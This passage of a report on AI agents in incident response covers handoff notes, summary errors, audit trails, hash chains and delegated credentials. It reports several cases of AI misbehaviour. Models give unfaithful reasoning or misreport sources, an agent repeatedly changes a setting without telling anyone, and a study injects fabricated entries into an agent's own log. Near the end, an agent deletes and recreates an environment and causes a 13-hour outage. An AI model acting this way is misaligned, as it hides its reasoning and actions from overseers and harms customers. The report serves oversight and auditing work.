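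A person who reviews the fix must also know enough to reject it. Darin Pope, a host of DevOps Paradox, gives the example of a program that crashes because a value is missing. An agent might add a check for the missing value without finding out why it was missing. The alert would clear, and an engineer at 3 a.m. could easily approve the change. OneUptime's 22 engineers release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it, so they may not know the code well enough to spot such a problem.

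Tane suggests starting cautiously, with the team's noisiest alert. An agent with read-only access posts its analysis before any engineer looks, and after two weeks the team counts how often the engineers concluded something that the agent had not. Even a sceptic like Long might accept this trial, because the agent changes nothing. But the noisiest alert is probably almost always harmless, so an agent that called everything harmless would do well. The team would learn more if it planted a few real problems among the alerts and had engineers reach their own conclusions before reading the agent's.

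## Passing an incident between shifts, teams and AI agents

An engineer who joins an incident late has to learn what is broken and what other people or agents have already changed. This happens at every *handoff*, the transfer of an unfinished incident to a new shift or a second team. At Anthropic, Palcuie says, London hands over on-call duty to the American West Coast at 6 p.m. This arrangement, known as *follow-the-sun*, lets people sleep at night, but a long incident passes repeatedly between people who rarely meet.

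### What the next person needs

The next person needs to know the service's current state, when someone last measured it, and whether it is getting better or worse. They also need a list of what the previous shift tried, including changes that didn't help but are still in place. An engineer who doesn't know that a colleague raised a time limit an hour ago may spend the evening investigating the effects of that change.

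The handoff note should separate possible causes that someone has ruled out from those nobody has tested, since both can look like abandoned ideas in a long discussion. Otherwise, the next shift may repeat finished work or skip an important test. The note should also list any actions still running, such as a staged release that will reach more servers in ten minutes, and name the person who is responsible for the next step.

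In *Passing the Baton*, Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) found little research on handoffs in security teams, so they drafted two templates and showed them to six incident responders. One is a checklist of 22 questions, and the other is a longer form with sections for actions taken, pending work and decisions. The responders thought the drafts covered all the relevant details but wanted a section on outages and technical difficulties. The checklist has a question about the suspected cause but none about how sure people are or what they have ruled out. An untested explanation could go under pending analysis in the longer form, but only if the writer thinks of it as pending.

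Several of the responders used the handoff mainly to point colleagues to tickets, which hold the technical details and a timestamped list of who did what. This keeps the details in one place, but someone who receives eight ticket numbers still has to work out which is urgent.

Kent and colleagues also list 21 strategies that earlier researchers observed at a NASA space centre, two Canadian nuclear plants, and railway and ambulance dispatch centres. For example, incoming staff look at the current status and recent history before the briefing, so that they can ask better questions. They then repeat the main points back. Outgoing staff delay the transfer if the process looks unstable, and sometimes watch their replacements work for a while afterwards. Staff use these strategies where mistakes can have serious consequences, which is a reason to try them but doesn't prove that each one prevents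 errors.

### Common ground

A complete note can still fail if the two people understand it differently. Suppose the outgoing engineer writes "payment is stable", meaning that it has been stable since they limited the retries, and assumes this is clear. The incoming engineer assumes it means the problem is over and removes the limit.

*Common ground* is researchers' term for the knowledge that people can safely treat as shared. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Clark and Brennan, who described conversation as a joint effort in which people keep judging what they can assume and what they must spell out. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues applied it to teams whose members depend on one another's actions. In their account, common ground is never complete, and people have to keep checking and repairing it.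 The most dangerous failures occur when one person wrongly believes that another knows something, because then neither has a reason to ask.

Responders lose common ground quickly during an incident. While one engineer reads logs, another changes a setting, the number of failed orders doubles and a third person joins the call. Each person's picture of the incident was right at a different time. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein calls keeping these pictures current "an active struggle against entropy". He writes that an AI assistant can tell a newcomer what is going on, but its answer soon goes out of date.

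### What structured handoffs did in hospitals

The best evidence on handoffs comes from medicine. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied nine hospitals where junior doctors handed over children's care. The programme, called I-PASS, gave them a fixed order for each patient:

- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
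- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might happen next and what to do about it
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

The researchers measured errors in 10,740 admissions over six months before the programme and six months after it, at the same time of year. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm from preventable errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

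The study had no control group, so something else may have improved care at the same time. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. The doctors who classified the errors didn't know which period each error came from, although the nurses who collected the data did. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and one hospital contributed much of the total. Without it, the overall reduction would have been about 17%.

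In a later study, which covered 32 hospitals and included adult medicine, reports of harm related to handoffs fell by nearly half, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Reports are weaker evidence than the earlier study's systematic search of medical records, because people don't report everything.

The five headings an operations team might copy are only part of I-PASS. The doctors also attended a two-hour workshop, practised in role-plays and received feedback from senior colleagues who observed them, and the study doesn't show how much each part contributed. Ward handoffs are also more regular than incident handoffs. A doctor passes on about a dozen patients in a session, usually in person, while an on-call engineer may pass on a single unexplained outage by text. The contingency plan and the repeated-back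 summary seem the most likely to help in incident response, because they address uncertainty and misunderstanding, which are common in both jobs. Diagnostic errors fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which is encouraging for incident work, but medication errors did not change significantly.

### What AI-written notes save and omit

Hospitals have also produced most of the evidence on handoff notes drafted by AI. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three hospitals in Taiwan where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, drafted notes from patients' records and nurses corrected and confirmed them. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift, to 1.2–2.5 minutes. After adjustment for hospital and shift, the saving was 63 seconds.

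Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, but the researchers did not classify the changes, so a change could be anything from rewording a phrase to correcting a dangerous mistake. Some of the figures also look unreliable. For each of the three shifts, one hospital reported the same number of changed drafts in October as in November. In every hospital, shift and month, the time the AI spent drafting was 15% of the time nurses spent reviewing, which suggests that someone calculated the split instead of measuring it. The total time saving is believable, but the study can't show how carefully nurses checked the drafts.

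Studies that did look for errors mostly found omissions:

| | What people examined | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency discharge notes | 50 AI drafts | 6 | 1 |
| Summaries of patients' charts | Doctors' comments on 147 AI summaries | 46 | 5 |

The first row comes from *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, in which the AI also cut writing time by more than half. The AI invented a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed this error, and the least experienced one left it in. When the six doctors wrote notes without AI, they left out the same items as the AI 58% of the time, so many of the AI's omissions may have been unimportant. The second row comes from *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, in which ten doctors were positive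 about the tool overall.

AI drafts can also be better than what people write. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, doctors revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a common standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI's text and 44.8% of the text written by other doctors.

Omissions from a handoff note are hard to catch because nothing in the note looks wrong. A reader can question a restart that never happened, but must check the original messages to discover that a real one was left out. Having a second AI check the note may not solve this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) concerns AI checkers of clinical notes that overlook missing information.

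There is much less evidence from operations, although teams already use these tools. One security centre that Thurner and colleagues interviewed was testing AI-written reports and was unsure whether their quality would satisfy its customers. The centre later said it was using the system regularly.

### From a chat channel to a summary

Most incident teams coordinate in a chat channel, so an assistant takes the material for a handoff note from there. It first collects the messages since the last handoff, including replies in side threads, and may add a call transcript. Anything people discussed elsewhere, or saw on a graph and never mentioned, is missing before the assistant starts writing the note.

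The assistant then selects what matters and puts it in order. *LLM4Log* (2026), a survey of AI tools for reading logs, finds that the quality of a summary depends heavily on which part of the logs the model receives. It describes one tool that selects and groups evidence before rewriting it, which keeps the summary closer to the data than asking a model to summarize all the logs at once.

If the material is too long, the assistant has to split it. Jajodia and colleagues did this with long security analyses by summarising the first piece, adding that summary to the second piece, summarising the result, and repeating this for the remaining pieces. Each later step therefore rewrites the information from the first piece again. A normal shift probably doesn't need this method, since 400 messages of 30 words each come to 12,000 words, which current models can read at once. A week-long incident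 with logs pasted into the channel might need it.

Palcuie asks Claude for a one-paragraph summary with links to the relevant threads, so that the incoming engineer doesn't have to read the 200 to 400 messages from London's day. He calls this "probably the single most uncomplicated win you can get into." He says it works only if the on-call engineer writes down each step in the channel and the reason for it. If an engineer checks the database and finds no problem but doesn't write that down, Claude can't include it in the summary.

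A model can also get simple facts wrong. *AutoDataBench* (2026) includes a made-up task in which an agent reads a night's alert emails and posts a list of the critical incidents still open at 07:00. Each incident has a number, and its latest email shows whether it is open. The agent succeeded in two of six attempts. If the team records each incident's status in a ticket system, ordinary software can produce this list without error, so the team has little reason to have a model infer it from messages.

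Bishop and colleagues tested a way to combine people's handoff reports with system logs. Participants worked on a task with interruptions and then wrote a report. Software extracted facts from the reports and logs, marked where each fact came from, and flagged conflicts between facts. A language model then wrote the handoff note using only these facts. This method kept about as much useful information as a model that simply summarised both sources, and it introduced much less misinformation. The test covered only 13 cases, and nobody tried to continue the work from the notes. The participants' reports also contained a lot of advice on strategy that was absent from the logs, which is another reason to keep people writing reports.

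### How an untested idea becomes a diagnosis

Omitting even one word from a summary can do harm. Suppose the faulty payment release goes out at 16:30 instead of 14:00. The page arrives at 17:15, and London hands over to California at 18:00.

| Where it appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Engineer's message, 17:25 | Possibly a capacity problem, untested. Calls to payment have tripled. |
| Assistant's update for managers, 17:40 | Likely capacity problem in payment, where calls have tripled. |
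| Assistant's handoff summary, 18:00 | Capacity problem in payment. Calls have tripled. |

The first summary changed "possibly" to "likely" and dropped "untested". The assistant then posted it in the channel, so the material for the second summary contained two messages about capacity. Both came from one engineer's guess, but they looked like agreement between two sources.

The California team adds servers at 18:15. The new servers start with empty memory and take some of the load, so checkout speeds up and the diagnosis seems right. But they run the same release, so their memory fills too. When checkout slows again, the team may well conclude that it needs more servers. Palcuie warns that engineers who are new to a team are just as easily persuaded when Claude blames demand for a problem caused by a lost cache.

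A qualifier is more likely to be lost with each rewrite. As an illustration, if each summary keeps a qualifier 90% of the time, the qualifier survives two summaries in a row 81% of the time and five 59% of the time. Once a summary drops a qualifier, later ones can't restore it unless someone goes back to the original message.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits written by two older OpenAI models. The errors included reporting an interim plan, written when one doctor handed over to another, as the final plan. The university analysts who used the Companion made the same kind of error when they deleted its statements of uncertainty from 26 tickets.

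A note with a separate place for untested explanations would have given the California team a reason to wait:

| Handoff at 18:00 | |
|---|---|
| Present state | Checkout slow since 17:15 and getting worse. 12% of orders failing at 17:55. |
| Tried | Raised checkout's time limit from two seconds to three at 17:35. No improvement. **Still in place.** |
| Ruled out | Slow payment database. Query times normal at 17:30 (link). |
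| Untested | Too few servers for demand. Calls have tripled, but nobody has checked whether orders have risen. |
| Untested | The 16:30 payment release. Payment team not reached yet. |
| Still running | Agent collecting traces until 18:30. Read-only. |
| Next step | Dana compares new orders with calls per order, then checks payment's memory since 16:30. No new servers before that. |
| If it gets worse | Above 20% failed orders, undo the payment release without waiting for the cause, once the payment team confirms that it is safe. |
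| Accepted | Dana, 18:04: "Capacity is only a guess. I'm checking orders first." |

Dana would find that orders were flat while calls per order had risen, which points to retries rather than a rush of shoppers. The last row shows that Dana understood the note, which a ticked box would not.

An assistant can fill in most of this table, but it should copy the status of each explanation from the engineer's own words and link to the message. It should also work from the original messages each time, without its earlier summaries, so that it can't count those summaries as new evidence.

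### Handoffs to and from agents

An agent that wakes an engineer at night is handing the incident to someone who has seen none of it. Somarouthu writes that on-call engineers at Amazon now review finished investigations at night instead of starting their own. A brief that took 13 minutes to prepare may contain measurements that are 13 minutes old, so the agent should measure the main symptoms again just before it calls. The engineer also needs to know immediately what decision they have to make, how long it can wait and what the agent has changed.

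Two of the control-room strategies would help here: limiting new actions during a briefing, and delaying the transfer while the process is unstable. An agent with write access could finish or undo its current step before handing over, and make no more changes until the engineer has accepted the incident. Otherwise the engineer would be reading an outdated description of the system.

The amount of detail matters as well. Somarouthu's agent used to post every step of its work in threads that customers could see. The posts were accurate but made the threads noisy, so the agent now posts a short message there and puts the rest in a work log.

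#### Agents that pass work through tickets

Agents also hand work to one another. Salem's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) describes three agents at the software company LaunchDarkly. One investigates an alert and writes a repair plan, another checks the plan, and the third writes the code change for an engineer to review. Passing work from one agent to the next was harder than getting each agent to do its job.

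At first, an agent posted its results in Slack and added an emoji that was supposed to start the next agent. This worked when Salem added the emoji by hand, but often failed when an agent did. The work then stopped, with no ticket showing where. Now the agents pass a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, and a change in the ticket's status starts the next agent. If a step fails, the ticket remains and someone can retry it.

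The checking agent reads the evidence and the original alert as well as the plan. This protects against the kind of error in the capacity example, because an agent that read only the plan could not discover that the plan's central claim had started as a guess.

Salem's system recognises repeated alerts about the same fault and ignores those that a person has already declined to fix. If an agent that couldn't finish had put its ticket in the "Won't Fix" column, the system would have ignored the next alert even though nobody had looked at the problem. Salem therefore added a separate "Waiting" column. When an agent moves a ticket there, it leaves a comment explaining what a person should check. Salem gives no figures on how many of the agents' repairs were correct, so the account is better evidence about how handoffs fail than about whether the system works.

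Agents that work at the same time need a shared record as well. Without one, ten of Amazon's agents might investigate ten alerts from the same failure and each report it to the team responsible. The agents use a shared list that accepts a new report only if nobody has already filed one for that incident, so the team gets a single ticket.

#### Notes for later sessions

An agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, so the notes it saves are a handoff to its future sessions. When an engineer corrects the Kiro agent, the agent stores the correction and loads it into every later session.

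This store once filled with text that nobody had meant as advice, because the software saved whatever text was waiting at the end of a session as a correction. When something interrupted a session, the waiting text was often a raw ticket comment. Later sessions loaded these comments as guidance along with the real corrections, so a remark such as "possibly a capacity problem" could influence investigations of unrelated incidents for months.

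The team now checks that each entry has the right structure before saving it, and removes bad entries every night. The check should stop raw comments, but a false lesson in the correct format, such as "When calls to payment triple, add servers", would pass. Storing the incident and the engineer behind each correction would let a reviewer check whether it was ever true, and an expiry date would require someone to review it again after the system had changed.

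### Whether AI can coordinate an incident

Hochstein's larger complaint in February 2026 was that companies were building AI to diagnose and repair faults but not to manage incidents. He argues that both people and AI coding tools are prone to *fixation*, the tendency to keep pursuing one explanation after it has stopped being useful. He doubts that any single agent will ever avoid it completely, so he expects some incidents will always need several responders with different views. Those responders need someone to track who is doing what and notice when a colleague is stuck. An assistant that only answers questions doesn't do this, because a person who is stuck may not know to ask.

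The argument for several responders is persuasive, but adding more agents may not provide the different views that make several responders useful. Kohli's nine models counted as only about two independent votes. A person who knows the payment team's release schedule might add more than another model reading the same graphs.

Four readers replied to the post. One described an agent changing a setting without telling anyone, someone else reverting it because it broke something, and the agent changing it again. Another made a similar point about untracked changes and favoured combining agents with engineers. A third, who works for a company building an AI incident manager, said the company wanted to fill exactly this gap.

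The fourth reader argued that faster diagnosis alone won't improve coordination. They had assessed 34 services and found that teams spending over a quarter of their time on reactive work were 2.3 times as likely to report 11 or more incidents a month. The reader thinks such teams are too busy to coordinate well, but the cause could easily run the other way, since more incidents create more reactive work.

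Hochstein said he would love to see someone build a good AI incident manager, and NeuBird's December product is an attempt at one. The hard part is knowing what each responder believes. A team could test this by pausing a drill halfway and asking everyone separately how many customers are affected, which explanations haven't been ruled out and who is working on each. If the answers agree less when an AI is in command than when a person is, the AI is not maintaining common ground, even if its summaries are good.

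## What the record of an AI-assisted incident must contain

Handoff notes are for people still working on an incident. Someone who reviews it a month later, perhaps because the same fault has returned, needs an *audit trail*, a record of what each person and system saw, suggested, approved and did, and when. If an engineer approved a wrong fix, the reviewer has to find out whether the data was misleading, the agent misread it, or the approval request left out something important.

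### From questions to fields

A team can work out what to record from the questions a reviewer will ask.

| Question | What to record | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assistant see? | The alert, each query, the data it returned, and the queries that failed | The tools that ran the queries |
| What produced the suggestion? | Versions of the model, prompt and runbooks | The software running the agent |
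| What did it propose, and how confident was it? | Cause, action, confidence and rejected alternatives | The agent's output |
| What did the operator see? | The request as it appeared on screen | The approval system |
| Who approved it? | The person, the time and the exact action | The approval system |
| What ran? | The command, the identity that ran it, and the start and end times | The system that carried it out |
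| What followed? | Later measurements and the confirmed cause | Monitoring data and the postmortem |

The agent is the best source for only one row, because it might omit a step or invent one. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises guidance that software should record each event as it happens instead of reconstructing everything at the end. The same guidance lists fields such as the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it accessed and the operation it performed. The fields don't include the rejected alternatives or what the operator saw on screen, which a reviewer needs to judge whether the approval was reasonable.

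The record should contain each query and the data it returned. Monitoring systems delete old data, so the same query may return nothing a month later. The record should also contain the model's answer, since repeated runs on the same incident often produce different diagnoses.

### An entry for the payment incident

In this illustrative entry, an agent investigated the 14:45 page, and Omar, the payment team's on-call engineer, approved its fix.

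| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Page at 14:45: more than 1% of checkout requests over two seconds |
| Agent | incident-agent, session 8841, read-only until 15:06 |
| Versions | Model build 12, prompt 31, rollback runbook 9 |
| Data retrieved (full results linked) | 14:47: of 200 slow checkouts, 188 were waiting for payment. 14:50: payment memory up from 35% at 14:00 to 97%. 14:52: payment release 318 went out at 14:00. 14:54: new orders flat, calls per order up from 1.0 to 2.6 |
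| Failed queries | 14:51: logs from 2 of 12 payment servers (timed out) |
| Proposed cause | Release 318 is filling payment's memory |
| Confidence | Engineers confirmed 14 of its last 20 diagnoses of this type |
| Alternatives | Rush of shoppers: rejected, because new orders are flat. Slow payment database: **not tested** |
| Proposed action | 14:58: return payment to release 317. Dry run passed; release 317 can read payments stored since 14:00 |
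| What the operator saw | Omar opened the request (screen linked) at 15:02, then the memory graph. He did not open the order count |
| Approval | Omar, 15:06, for release 317 on all 12 servers |
| Action | incident-agent on behalf of Omar, 15:07 to 15:12, all 12 servers |
| Result | Checkout within its target from 15:16. Payment memory steady at 38% at 16:30 |
| Added a week later | Postmortem confirmed the cause: release 318 never removes objects from its cache |

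The record includes the 16:30 memory reading because a restart would also have cleared the alert for a while. The confirmed cause has its own row so that nobody judges Omar's decision at 15:06 by what the team learned a week later.

The entry shows that Omar had the request for four minutes and looked at one graph. It can't show whether he understood the graph, but "approved by Omar" alone would show even less. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post on agents and identity, Fisher and Galluzzo warn that approving requests by reflex undermines the accountability that approval should provide.

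### Whose name is in the log

The action row lists both the agent and Omar. Many teams could not produce such a row, because people often share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own accounts. NIST criticises this practice. If the agent used Omar's account, the log would show that Omar rolled back the payment service, even if the agent did it while he was asleep. If both changed the service that afternoon, a reviewer could not tell their changes apart. The team also couldn't withdraw the agent's access without locking Omar out.

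*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for one party to act for another. Both use a *token*, a digital pass that a program presents to a service. In *impersonation*, the token identifies only Omar, so the service can't distinguish the agent from him. In *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both of them.

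*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies delegation to AI agents. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and credentials that soon expire. When it acts for a person, its token names the agent in one field and the person in another. The language model never sees the credentials, because hostile text in a log could cause it to reveal them. According to Somarouthu, Amazon's Kiro agent goes further by getting a new credential for each session that covers only the task it has declared. This would let a reviewer trace an action to a single investigation.

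Under the same proposal, the agent should ask a separate authorisation server to confirm approval with the person, for example through a notification on their phone. A click on "approve" in the agent's own window is not sufficient. The evidence that Omar approved the rollback would therefore come from a system the agent does not control.

This work is unfinished. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' proposal and replaced it with its own draft. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual proposal, points out that no standard defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential, for what, and through which chain of delegation. That is a problem when agents hand work to one another, as the three at LaunchDarkly do. A token can list the earlier agents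 in a chain, but another IETF draft notes that this list is only informational and that the existing standard doesn't define how to preserve and check it at each step.

### Detecting changes to the record

Even an entry with the right fields is of little use if someone can edit it unnoticed. A *hash chain* makes edits detectable by giving each entry a fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

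In a toy version, each entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the event's time, written as a number, and seven times the previous fingerprint. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:58, agent proposes rollback | 7 × 0 + 1458 = 1458 | 458 |
| 2. 15:06, Omar approves | 7 × 458 + 1506 = 4712 | 712 |
| 3. 15:07, rollback starts | 7 × 712 + 1507 = 6491 | 491 |

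Suppose someone later changes the approval time to 15:01 to make the response look faster. A checker recalculates the second fingerprint as 7 × 458 + 1501 = 4707, which gives 707 instead of the stored 712. If the editor also replaces 712 with 707, the third entry no longer fits, because its fingerprint should now be 456 but the log still has 491.

Real systems usually use SHA-256, a function that calculates the fingerprint from every character of an entry. The toy example has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find a false entry that matches. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version in which a checking program recalculates the whole chain and reports the first mismatch.

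#### Rewriting or shortening the chain

Someone who controls the entire log can get around the check by changing the approval time and replacing 712 with 707 and 491 with 456, which leaves a consistent chain. Catching this requires a copy of the original last fingerprint, 491, stored where the editor can't reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that supplies its latest fingerprint so that operators can store it elsewhere.

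Deleting the end of the log also leaves a valid chain. Without the third entry, the first two still match, and the log looks as if the rollback never started. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a tool for screening genetic designs, therefore recommends storing the entry count and the last fingerprint outside the log.

Amazon's cloud offers a version of this for its activity logs. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes a file, delivered every hour, that contains the fingerprints of that hour's logs and the digital signature of the previous file. Amazon signs each file with its own private key, so a customer's administrator can't change a log and then rebuild the chain to match.

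#### Events that nobody logged

A hash chain protects only the entries added to it. If the agent restarted a server at 14:55 and its software never logged the restart, every fingerprint would still match. An invented entry would also get a valid fingerprint.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The log's hash chain detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the agent's software detected all 28. The hash chain worked as designed, but the false records were already in the log when it calculated the fingerprints.

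A reviewer could find the missing restart by comparing the agent's log with the server's own record of when it started. Even a log kept outside the agent has gaps if the agent can reach a system by a route the log doesn't cover. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a single genuine record can prove an agent broke a rule, but proving that it never did requires independent records that would have captured any violation. A team that sends every change through one control system, as Google does, is much better placed to prove this.

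### The model's account of its reasons

When an agent explains how it reached its diagnosis, the audit trail should label the explanation separately from the events. The explanation is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what influenced the diagnosis.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as an answer that a supposed expert prefers. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is incomplete. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier tests found low rates of faithful reasoning in Claude and DeepSeek-R1. In an incident, the hint might be an engineer's message that says "possibly a capacity problem". The assistant could adopt this idea but cite only the graphs, and a reviewer would think that it had reached the conclusion independently.

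*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that misreport a source because its content conflicts with their training. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning, the model labeled the source misinformation and then misreported it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to misreport the source without mentioning in its reasoning that it was doing so. DeepSeek-V3 reported the source faithfully 81% of the time. These percentages probably don't carry over to incident work, because error logs are less contentious than the documents tested and at least two of the models are old. But Claude's failures are a good reason to save the original instruction in the incident record. Its reasoning looked responsible, and only a reader who knew the task could see that the model had done something else.

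Links to the data are more dependable than the agent's explanations. Somarouthu writes that the Kiro agent links every claim it posts to the query behind it. A reviewer can open the query and check the claim, however the model arrived at it. The explanation is still worth keeping because it may show where the agent misread a graph.

### A record of competing explanations

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe an assistant that keeps the alternatives and the remaining doubts beside its diagnosis. It works as follows:

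1. The assistant lists two to four possible causes and breaks each into claims that data could support or contradict.
2. Specialist agents, for example for networks or storage, retrieve measurements and judge whether each claim has support, is contradicted or needs more evidence.
3. The assistant scores each cause by adding up the support for its claims and subtracting the contradictions. Each judgement counts as the specialist's confidence multiplied by 1.5, 1 or 0.75, depending on the claim's priority.
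4. It ends with one of four labels: resolved, provisionally resolved, need more evidence, or stalled.

In the payment incident, a specialist with 0.8 confidence in the high-priority claim "memory began rising at 14:00" would add 1.2 to the score for the release. The score ranks the causes but is not a probability, and it grows when specialists judge the same claim repeatedly.

The researchers tested JustDiag on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre, using Gemini 3 Flash, and compared it with the same system without the structured record. GPT-5.4 graded the diagnoses against accounts written by engineers, and separately graded how well each system documented its evidence, alternatives and uncertainty.

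| | JustDiag | Without the structured record |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis score | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Documentation score | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Incidents labelled "resolved" | 61 | 65 |
| Minutes per incident | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Tool calls per incident | 33.7 | 23.5 |

The better documentation score is expected, because it measures what JustDiag was built to record. The 6.7-point gain in the diagnosis score is more interesting but less certain. If the two sets of scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would run from just below 0 to about 14. Comparing the scores incident by incident might narrow the interval, but Bi and colleagues don't report that comparison. JustDiag also made 43% more tool calls, so some of the gain may come from looking at more data.

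In one incident, a flood of connections overwhelmed a machine and slowed its disks. The simpler system identified the disks as the cause and labelled the incident "resolved". JustDiag listed the connection flood as the most likely cause, which matches the engineers' account, but kept the disks and a memory problem as alternatives. It labelled the incident "stalled" and recommended one more check. An engineer with that record would know what to do next, while the simpler system's answer would probably have led them to investigate the disks.

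In another incident, JustDiag made the mistake it had avoided in the first. The engineers attributed the incident to a burst of incoming traffic, but JustDiag attributed it to slow disk writes and labelled it "resolved". JustDiag's record did not list a traffic burst as a possible cause, so no specialist tested that explanation. The only alternatives to the disk explanation were a processor problem and a memory problem. The disk explanation scored 18.73 and the nearest alternative 0.98, with no important conflicts and every claim examined. Reviewers should therefore also check which explanations are missing from the list of rejected alternatives.

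### Privacy, cost and readability

A complete record can contain customers' names, passwords that a program logged by mistake, and details that would help an attacker. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or fingerprint of an access token instead of the token itself, so that nobody can steal the token from the log. A fingerprint protects a short value poorly unless the calculation includes a secret key, because someone who has the fingerprint of a four-digit code could otherwise try all 10,000 codes until one matches.

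Teams can also delete sensitive data without breaking the hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* calculates its fingerprints from the decisions and fingerprints of the data, and stores the encrypted data separately. After a set period it erases the data, keeps the entry and logs the erasure. A reviewer could still prove that the agent read a payment log at 14:51 and what it did next, but could no longer check whether the agent read the log correctly. So it makes sense to keep the data at least until the postmortem is finished, and longer where the law requires it.

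The record also exposes operators to scrutiny. The payment entry shows which graph Omar opened and which one he didn't. That helps the team improve the approval screen, but if managers use it to assign blame, engineers will learn to open every graph whether or not they read it. A team that wants blameless postmortems should limit who can see these details.

Storage is usually the smallest burden. JustDiag processed about 218,000 tokens (pieces of words) per incident, or roughly a megabyte of text. At the Kiro agent's rate of 250 investigations a month, that would be about a quarter of a gigabyte. The extra investigation is a larger burden, since JustDiag took 45% longer than the simpler system, and two extra minutes can matter in an outage.

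Reading the record takes the most effort. JustDiag produced an average of 61 items and 68 links between them per incident, and the connection flood alone had 139 items. Engineers found even ARGUS's much shorter briefs too dense. Most people will read only a summary, so the summary should include the failed queries and untested explanations, and link to the full record for anyone who doubts it.

### Postmortems drafted by AI

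For many incidents, the postmortem is the summary that people read later. Palcuie used to hate writing them because someone had to assemble the timeline from chat threads. At Anthropic, Palcuie now gives Claude the incident's chat channel, the call transcript and a template, and gets a readable draft.

Palcuie finds the drafts weak on causes. Claude tends to name a single cause, such as the latest release, when an incident usually has several. In the payment incident, a draft might list only release 318 and omit the retry setting that tripled the traffic, or the habit of ignoring memory warnings. Claude also lacks the history behind a system, such as why a team never tested its backup database, and nobody is likely to type that into the channel during an outage.

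Palcuie's team tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a person wherever it is uncertain, and the postmortem does not become official until people have resolved every one. This draws reviewers to the passages Claude is unsure about, but it can't catch mistakes Claude is confident about. Since models are often overconfident, reviewers should check every cause and proposed repair, including those without a todo.

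#### How an unchecked draft spreads

Palcuie has seen a "loss of truth" when unreviewed drafts circulate in a company. Assistants that search past incidents can make this worse. Suppose a draft wrongly attributes the slow checkout to a shortage of servers, and the team files it without review. The next time checkout slows down, the assistant finds the draft and suggests the same cause. The engineer adds servers, which helps for an hour, and the assistant drafts a second postmortem that also blames a shortage of servers. A later search would find two incidents that seem to confirm each other, although the second only repeats the first one's mistake.

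The small model in the experiment on banking incidents copied causes from past cases in much the same way. A wrong postmortem is also more persuasive than a wrong chat message, because it looks like the result of a finished investigation.

A team can prevent much of this by keeping drafts out of the search index until a named person has checked the causes against the audit trail. Each postmortem should link to the events that support it and list any earlier postmortems that the assistant used. If someone later discovers that one of those earlier postmortems was wrong, the team can find and correct the others that relied on it.

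## Who answers for an AI-suggested action

An audit trail can show that the agent proposed a rollback and Omar approved it, but people still have to decide who should answer for the result. Suppose the dry run had tested only a few old records, release 317 could not read the newer payments after all, and the shop lost 400 orders.

The agent's proposal, the weak dry run and Omar's approval were all *causes* of the loss, since it would not have happened without them. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask. Omar can explain the approval, and the engineers who built the dry run can explain why it tested so little. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty. Customers would normally claim from the shop, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work.

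An AI agent can cause a loss but cannot answer for it, because nobody can hold it to the explanations it writes and it has no money to pay a claim. People looking for someone to blame therefore tend to pick the last person involved in the decision, even if others had more power to prevent the loss.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

Engineers can also let Kiro, the Amazon coding tool behind Somarouthu's on-call agent, make changes to systems. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had done so in mid-December. Kiro's chosen action was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

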